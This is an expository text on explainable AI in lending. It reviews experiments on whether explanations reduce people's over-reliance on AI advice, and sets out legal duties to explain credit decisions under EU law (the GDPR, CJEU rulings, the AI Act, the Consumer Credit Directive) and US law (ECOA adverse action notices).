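The officer is right equally often with and without explanations, so the totals alone show no effect. But with explanations the officer corrects only six of the model's 20 mistakes instead of ten, which leaves four more of the applicants whom the model gets wrong with a wrong decision.

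Part of the reason is that an explanation usually presents only the evidence for the model's answer. In the beer reviews, for example, highlighted words in a positive opening sentence could lead a reader to stop there and miss a negative ending. People may also treat any stated reason as a sign of competence. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. For small requests, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested similar placebo explanations in a nutrition app in 2019. Their 30 participants reported similar trust in the app whether its explanations were real or empty, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

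Professional training does not necessarily protect people from bad AI advice. In a 2023 randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73.0% of the time without help. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That difference of about two points could easily have been chance, so the study found no clear evidence that explanations protected clinicians from the biased advice.

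Better understanding does not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanation interfaces, including a conversational assistant, increased people's understanding of the model and their trust in it. Over-reliance also increased, which the paper attributes partly to the gains in understanding and trust. People who found the explanations more useful were less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

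### What the averages show

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

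The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

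Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less effort into studying explanations. That may go too far, because an average over many kinds of explanation can hide some that work. They acknowledge that explanations may matter in combination with other factors, such as the type of AI, and that they had too few studies to test this.

A later analysis covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents for most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

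That finding is consistent with the work on over-reliance. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person accept its advice more often will tend to make them do better than they would alone, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

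### Reading more into an explanation than it supports

People can also misunderstand the explanation itself. Xuan and colleagues showed nine interviewees three explanations of a decision about a credit card limit, one at a time: a counterfactual, a SHAP attribution, and a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied. The interviewees often assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and they made similar mistakes with other kinds of explanation.

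The interviewees mostly understood the information each explanation gave directly. When a question went beyond that information, they rarely said they couldn't tell. Four of the nine thought a negative attribution showed which way to change the feature, which an attribution cannot show. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve and assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to others.

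Giving people more explanations did not correct these mistakes. When the interviewees saw all three together, they had everything they needed to answer the questions, but they tended to rely on their favourite. They took it as confirmation when another explanation seemed to agree with their favourite, and some ignored explanations that seemed to conflict with it. A chatbot that responded to each question with the right type of explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

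Experts make such mistakes too. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about popular interpretability tools, including SHAP. Xuan and colleagues summarise the result as widespread misuse. Smith and colleagues say the tools' charts often gave data scientists a false sense of security. This is a serious problem for a lender that relies on its engineers to check a model, because an engineer who misreads a chart may approve a faulty model more confidently than one who never saw the chart.

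### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the model's advice. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate all 12 apartment prices, then showed them the model and let them revise their estimates. Participants who saw the model's coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. But the researchers had also shortened the training and mixed the unusual apartments in with the others, so the early estimates may not be the only reason for the improvement.

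Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea more directly in 2021, with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. A lender that made its loan officers decide first would lose some of the time the model was supposed to save, and might have to impose a procedure they disliked.

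A simpler remedy is to warn people about unusual cases. In the fourth experiment on apartment prices, some participants saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments. Without the note, people who could see the model's coefficients were again worse than the black-box group at correcting its large errors. With the note, the difference essentially disappeared. However, the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A lender would need software to recognise unusual applicants, and it would miss some of them.

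Another approach is to show the evidence for more than one answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported the model's answer for some participants, and the words on both sides for others. Highlighting both reduced over-reliance, but people were more accurate overall when they saw only the evidence for the model's answer. The researchers then tried showing both sides only when the model was unsure. People's agreement with the model seemed to move in the right direction, but their accuracy did not improve significantly over the other kinds of explanation.

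To help people who misread explanations, Xuan and colleagues developed a chatbot that first tells them why an explanation cannot answer their question and then shows them one that can. They tested it on 316 people, some of whom saw attributions and others curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. A second used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full version. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often people recognised that the explanation could not answer a question.

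| Help received | With attributions | With curves | Average time for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% | 10.1 minutes |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% | 15.7 minutes |
| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% | 16.2 minutes |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they were not simply answering "cannot tell" more often. For attributions, they got 80.4% of those questions right, compared with 67.6% for people who had only the explanation. But the improvement took about six extra minutes, and participants had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions. They still missed more than a third of the questions that went beyond the explanation.

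Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed the problem, because the three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. With attributions, the version that only pointed out limits helped people understand the explanation better but made them rate it as less detailed. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore choose ones that people misread.

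### What volunteers can and cannot show

Most of these experiments used paid volunteers on tasks that stand in for real decisions. Because researchers assign people to conditions at random, they can attribute a difference in behaviour to how they presented the model. Such experiments are therefore well suited to comparing two displays or testing whether people can understand an explanation at all.

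Success on one stand-in task may not carry over to another. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature apartment model were the best at predicting its outputs, but they did not make better use of its advice. A researcher who tested only their predictions would have judged the transparent model a success. Results also depend on who takes part. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, so results from these platforms may underestimate what a trained loan officer would gain.

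In the experiments on reliance, participants receive advice and make the decision, as a loan officer would. A refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, and wants to know whether the refusal was correct and what she can do about it. Researchers can ask volunteers to imagine being in her place. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) describes a scenario in which participants were to imagine applying for a loan of €1,500, with details such as five years in employment and a car. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), one scenario concerned a fictional applicant whom an automated system had refused. The explanation listed 11 factors in alphabetical order, including his gender, but not how much each had counted.

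Studies like these, which use imagined refusals, can show whether an explanation seems fair or trustworthy to someone with nothing at stake. They cannot show whether it would help a real applicant notice an error in her records, because the details are invented and a volunteer cannot tell that one is wrong. They also end within minutes, so they cannot show whether she would pay off her debt and reapply. Real applicants might read an explanation more carefully than volunteers because they need the money, or less carefully because they are upset, and these studies cannot show which.

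A lender could test whether its explanations help refused applicants by randomly assigning them different explanations and recording how many corrected errors, reapplied and eventually got a loan. Such a trial might take years, and the lender would have to be willing to discover that its current explanations don't work.

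## Explanation duties in European Union law

Lenders in the European Union can't choose whether to explain an automated refusal. Three laws require explanations, and more than one can apply to the same refusal:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers decisions that computers make about people from their personal data.
- The AI Act of 2024 covers uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring.
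- The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers most consumer loans.

The explanation duties in European Union law do not name a method such as SHAP. Courts and data protection authorities have had to work out what an explanation must contain, often in disputes about credit scores.

### The GDPR and the early dispute

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) must at least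 let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. The right to one, if it exists, comes from two other places. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information unprompted. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the law and do not create rights by themselves.

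In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not, because lawmakers had put the explanation in the recital and left it out of Article 22. They interpreted "the logic involved" as a general description of the system, which a controller could write before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their rights, and that people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal to use counterfactuals, also from 2017, was partly a way to avoid this dispute, since a lender could provide them whether or not the law required it.

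Under the narrow interpretation, the lender would only have to tell the refused loan applicant that it considers time in the job, missed payments and debt, while under the broad one it would have to tell her how these factors affected her application.

### Who decides when a bank buys a score

Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau instead of calculating their own. The largest bureau in Germany is SCHUFA, which by its own account holds data on about 68 million people. According to GRC World Forums, a woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA gave her some basic information but refused to explain its method in detail, which it considered commercially sensitive. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and she took both to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

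Nobody seemed to owe her an explanation. The law professor Katrin Blasek (2025) explains that a bank in this position could reply that it had made no automated decision of its own, while SCHUFA gave out only general information about how it produced scores. SCHUFA knew how the score came about but left the decision to the bank.

In December 2023, the CJEU closed this gap in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The credit bureau then has the duties attached to automated decisions. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, pointed out that the Court had not determined when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it, which became the central issue in later cases.

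### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain its logic. The bureau went to court and argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court ruled against the bureau, finding that she could not understand from this how the score had come about.

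The bureau provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, nevertheless considered the duty fulfilled, so CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, even though the phone company had refused her a ten-euro contract because of the assessment the bureau sent it. The bureau's account was therefore implausible, and there were clear signs that it explained something other than the assessment that harmed her.

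The Vienna court asked an expert what the bureau would have to disclose at a minimum. The expert listed:

1. the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula behind the score;
3. the value that CK had received for each factor; and
4. the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the bureau would have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

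In the loan example, the applicant could use the four items to calculate her score of 20 herself. With the extra list, she could check whether the lender had used the formula it gave her. One score for each of the eight kinds of applicant would be enough for this check.

### What the Court required

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result in the person's own case. Its main reason, similar to the one Selbst and Powles had given, was that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively use their right to contest it. The Court also used recital 71 to support this interpretation, although the recital is not binding by itself.

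The controller has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person would not find either of them concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). It therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the standard, though it did not forbid a controller to disclose a formula along with a proper explanation. A controller also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

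The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation that told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. The Court did not require this form of explanation or specify which differences the controller has to mention.

That omission matters in the loan example. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. If the payment record is wrong, she knows what to dispute. But if the records of her job and her debt are wrong instead, correcting both would also get her the loan, and the lender's explanation gives her no reason to check either. The Court tied the right to an explanation to a person's ability to contest decisions, so it is also unclear whether a lender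 has to mention the changes that would help her succeed next time.

The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. A lender that explained a neural network with a LIME surrogate would be describing the surrogate's procedure, not the network's. The Court did not discuss such techniques, but a counterfactual that the lender has tested on the model itself seems legally safer.

The Court pointed out that CK could use her ordinary right of access to obtain the profile the phone company had received. The bureau would then have to explain why that result differed from the one it had given her.

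### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests must be balanced in each case. A controller that considers the information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same applies to information about third parties, such as the list of other people's scores that the expert had asked for.

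This is a considerable change for credit bureaus. Blasek notes that in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, applying an earlier data protection law, let SCHUFA keep its formula, weightings and method of forming comparison groups secret.

The arrangement also determines who can check that an explanation is faithful. CK may never see the evidence, but an authority can demand it, because the GDPR lets authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks. This may include direct access to the model, which Bordt and colleagues prefer to explanations. Authorities may not have the staff to use this power. Domestic complaints to the Austrian authority rose from 3,019 in 2024 to 5,300 in 2025, while its staff numbers, according to its annual report, were falling in real terms.

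### What authorities and courts did next

Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit bureaus' trade association that it now expected a high standard of explanation. A general description of the scoring method would probably not suffice, and the explanation would have to refer to the individual case. Bureaus that relied on trade secrets would have to disclose them to the authority, and those that failed to explain their scores risked a fine.

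In October 2025, it applied this standard to a bureau whose answer had contained the basic data but no intelligible account of the calculation. In its annual report, the Datenschutzbehörde lists what it ordered the bureau to explain:

- which specific personal data it uses to calculate the score, and by which mathematical and statistical principles;
- how important each piece of data is to the result; and
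- how the score might affect the person's chances of getting a contract.

The order was not yet final when the report appeared. It is more specific than the CJEU's judgment but, as summarised, does not state the reference point on which the importance of a piece of data depends.

In another case, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb represented a consumer who had complained to the Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, about the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority decided in September 2025 that KSV1870 could no longer calculate and pass on scores about the complainant for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent. Such a ban goes further than an order to explain, because even a good explanation cannot make up for the lack of a legal basis for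 the decision.

In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court narrowed the right considerably (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A man had asked a credit bureau for information in April 2021. A mail-order company had requested his score two years earlier, and a bad score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this was enough to require an explanation. The bureau objected that it could not owe one merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The highest court agreed and overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that any company had made a specific decision about him based on the score.

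The ruling follows the wording of the GDPR, but it means people have to establish that a decision rested on the score before they can find out how the score was produced. This can be difficult because a shop that removes the option of paying by invoice may never mention a score. More than five years after his first request, the man still had no final ruling that he was entitled to an explanation.

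In December 2025, the same court had already rejected the idea that a mere possibility was enough. In that case, the bureau had added to its explanation during the proceedings and argued that the dispute was over. The data protection authority replied that even the longer version fell short. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's headnote *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025) records that the court could not treat the dispute as settled by the added explanation without first deciding how far the right to information extends.

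German courts have differed over what a claimant must show. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them decisively, and left the bureau to prove otherwise (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Three months later, OLG München, an appeal court, saw no basis for an order against scoring unless the claimant set out a decision that rested decisively on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). Bayreuth's presumption seems fairer because the bureau and its client know how they use the score and the applicant does not, though she would still need to identify a refusal. The CJEU may have to clarify Article 22 again, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further referral on automated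 scoring.

The loan applicant would have an easier time than these claimants. The lender refused her directly, using its own model, so she can identify both the decision and the organisation that made it.

### SCHUFA's simpler score

SCHUFA has since replaced its method with one that lets people calculate their own scores. The new score started on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026). It runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. PwC Legal notes that the old method used about 250 data points. Someone who has never missed a payment gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled a missed payment gets 100. SCHUFA calls the new system the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. It attributes the change to new consumer habits and people's wish for control over their data, though the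 court rulings must have made the old secrecy harder to defend.

This is roughly what Rudin recommends. Because the points simply add up, a person can see what each criterion contributes without any attribution method.

People still complain about their scores. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) evaluated cases that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others lost points for changing their electricity supplier, moving house or never having wanted a credit card. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Several asked why their rating had dropped when SCHUFA changed its method, and got only general replies. Advisers pick out especially striking cases for this collection, so it cannot show how common such problems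 are.

Many of these people understood which criterion had lowered their score but did not accept that it should count. Publishing the points shows how SCHUFA arrived at 695, but not why the age of someone's oldest credit card would help predict whether they will pay their bills.

SCHUFA says that consumers and companies now see the same score, but only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry-specific scores had switched to the new one, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. It expected about 50% to have switched by the end of 2026. If a bank still uses an old score, the new score that a customer looks up played no part in the bank's decision. CK had much the same problem. Banks also consider other information, so even the right score may not be enough for a customer to explain a refusal.

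### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A lender that uses a scoring model is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it built the model itself. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A loan formula written by hand would probably fall outside this definition, but a model trained on data about past borrowers would fall within it.

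Four articles deal with explanations of high-risk systems or with the understanding they require.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions for use |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | Staff who supervise the system | A design that lets people understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
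| 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that a high-risk system is making or assisting with a decision about them |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

The first two concern professionals. Under Article 13, a provider that sells the lender a model must supply, where applicable, information that helps the lender explain the model's outputs. Article 14 requires a design that helps supervisors stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Explanations often increased over-reliance in experiments, so a provider cannot assume that adding SHAP plots makes human oversight effective.

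Article 86 of the AI Act matters most to a loan applicant. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a loan officer makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. For Article 86 to apply, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

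The required content is less demanding in one respect, because the lender has to explain only the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. This is not quite the same as explaining how the system arrived at its output. "The system gave you 20 points, and our loan officer followed it" describes the system's role accurately. The Act does not define "main elements of the decision", so whether they include her missed payment and her debt is open to interpretation. They probably should, because the explanation could hardly be meaningful without them.

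The right to an explanation under Article 86 has three limits. It does not cover systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. EU or national law can provide for exceptions. The right applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides it.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes from this last limit that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, since the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans but not for all credit scoring. A phone company that checks a customer's credit before offering a contract, as in CK's case, is not necessarily granting credit under the directive. If one of its employees takes the final decision, the GDPR may not give the customer a right to an explanation either,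 but Article 86 could.

### When the right under Article 86 begins

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers had already postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply only from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). These sections contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, as well as Article 6, which classifies the listed systems as high-risk.

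Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the lawmakers did not postpone. Going by the wording alone, people have therefore had a right since August 2026 to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rule that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

The literal reading is defensible. A lender doesn't need Article 6 to see that Annex III, a published list, includes credit scoring. Lawmakers could also have postponed Article 86 with the other provisions, but did not.

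The arguments for the later date seem stronger. The right concerns a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6 determines which systems have that status. A deployer also needs information from the provider to explain anything, and the provider's duty to supply it starts in December 2027. Under Article 111, the Act's transitional rule, private operators of high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date do not have to comply with the Act unless the design later changes significantly. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, that date has also moved to the new deadline. If so, a lender whose model was in use before December 2027 would not owe an explanation under Article 86 before then, and might not owe one afterwards unless it significantly changed the model's design.

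Commentators have given the question little attention. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the new dates without mentioning Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte ties the date for high-risk systems to their classification under Article 6, which fits the later date better. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a cautious deployer might answer requests for an explanation anyway, since it may have to explain the same decision under the GDPR or the credit directive.

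### The Consumer Credit Directive

The newest of these duties is probably the most useful to the loan applicant. Directive 2023/2225 requires EU countries to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), if an assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention from the lender. This includes the right to get an explanation, to express a view and to ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision.

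The explanation must be clear and comprehensible. Górski notes that it must cover the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and the significance and effects of that processing on the decision.

The processing only has to be part of the assessment. The applicant therefore need not show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender drew strongly on somebody else's score, an issue that has caused much trouble under the GDPR. A lender cannot escape the duty by having an employee approve each refusal. It also has to answer for the result even if it does not know how a bureau calculated a score that it bought. In that case, it will need more information from the bureau than bureaus have traditionally been willing to give.

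The directive does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000. It also works through national laws, which may differ in detail. Germany used its implementing law to add Section 37a to its data protection act, applicable from November 2026. The federation vzbv describes the section as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements for transparency and for the data that bureaus may use. People still have to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR. The federation also asks how consumers will learn what effect a score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract, which the Austrian court expects them to establish.

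A second provision of the directive may reduce the need for some explanations. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate. A borrower who asks what his flat has to do with his finances would be objecting to the use of that data, and a clearer explanation of the calculation would not resolve his objection.

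### Proposed changes and missing standards

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it in the same package of digital reforms that contained the AI Omnibus. The new version would present automated decisions as permitted under certain conditions instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The regulation that lawmakers adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. The proposal mainly concerns when companies may automate decisions. A lender with more freedom to automate would still have to explain the logic under Article 15(1)(h).

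Official guidance on what makes an explanation adequate dates from 2018 and is fairly general. The CJEU and the Datenschutzbehörde both refer to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted that year. These advise controllers to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and to use "real, tangible examples". They do not require a complex explanation of the algorithm or its full disclosure. For a refused loan, the guidelines suggest naming the main characteristics the lender considered, the source of the information and its relevance.

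The European standards meant to spell out the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may add more technical rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that delays in developing these standards were one reason the requirements were postponed. However, the standards will mainly guide providers on Articles 13 and 14, and a standard for a system's design would not necessarily determine what a deployer has to write to an applicant.

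In the meantime, a lender can comply with all the general wording and still choose what to tell the applicant. The guidelines call for the main characteristics, but do not specify how to identify them or whom to compare the applicant with. Depending on the comparison, the lender could defend a letter that mentions her debt or one that omits it.

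## Explanation duties in the United States and other countries

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending. It expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and that people who knew the reasons could correct mistakes or improve their credit. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the refused loan applicant would not have to show that the decision was automated, as she might have to under the EU's GDPR.

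### The adverse action notice

A lender that turns an applicant down owes her an adverse action notice. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the ECOA. The CFPB counts three things as adverse action:

- refusing to lend roughly the amount requested, or on roughly the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer;
- closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the change affects practically a whole class of accounts; and
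- refusing a request for a higher credit limit.

A lender doesn't owe a notice if it acts because the account is currently in default or if it doesn't offer the kind of credit requested.

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can state its reasons in the notice, or tell the applicant she has 60 days to ask for them and then provide them within 30 days of her request. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally. Business applicants with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

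The reasons must be "specific" and include the "principal" ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too few points, so "you scored 20 and needed 55" would not be enough. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

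However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The law therefore requires less than most people would call an explanation. The applicant learns which factors mattered, but not how much, in which direction or in what combination.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample forms, one of which has a checklist of 23 common reasons and a space for others. Three of them are close to the factors that counted against the loan applicant: "Length of employment", "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". The last would be wrong if the lender's model used the size of her debt but not her income. The lender would then have to write its own reason, because ticking the closest box does not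 satisfy the rule.

### A second list for credit scores

Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a decision rests at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. It covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Under the U.S. Code, whoever takes the decision must tell the person:

- the credit score it used, if any, and the key factors that lowered that score;
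- which bureau supplied the report, and that the bureau did not make the decision; and
- that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors.

The key factors must be listed in order of their effect on the score. There can be at most four, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

These factors explain the bureau's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's refusal. The CFPB does not accept either list in place of the other. Suppose a bureau gave an applicant a low score because her credit cards were close to their limits, but the lender refused her mainly because she had only recently started her job. Her letter would need both lists, and she would have to realize that paying down the cards might raise her score without getting her the loan.

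Her rights also depend on where the information came from, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories. If the lender buys the history from a consumer reporting agency, she can get a free copy and dispute it. If the lender gets it directly from her landlord, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her only to learn the nature of the information, and only if she asks in writing. In both cases, the lender must still give her the reasons ECOA requires. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can also act as proxies in unfair lending.

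### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders call the standard phrases in these notices reason codes. A scorecard such as SCHUFA's shows directly where an applicant lost points. For a more complex model, lenders have to calculate attributions first, and Evite and colleagues note that SHAP is common in credit risk. Turning its output into a notice takes several steps:

1. Choose a reference group and calculate an attribution for each feature.
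2. Discard the features that raised the applicant's score.
3. Add together features that describe the same thing, such as the balances on several credit cards, and match each group to a phrase.
4. Rank the groups by the number of points they took off, and report the top few.

Each step involves a choice. In the third step, for example, ten features that each lowered the score by a few points can outrank a single feature with a larger effect if the lender groups them. If the lender does not group them, the notice may omit all ten.

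The CFPB's official interpretation discusses only a few of these choices, including the first, the reference group. The lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to those of either method. The sample letter for credit scoring also gives the reasons applicants "did not score well compared with other applicants".

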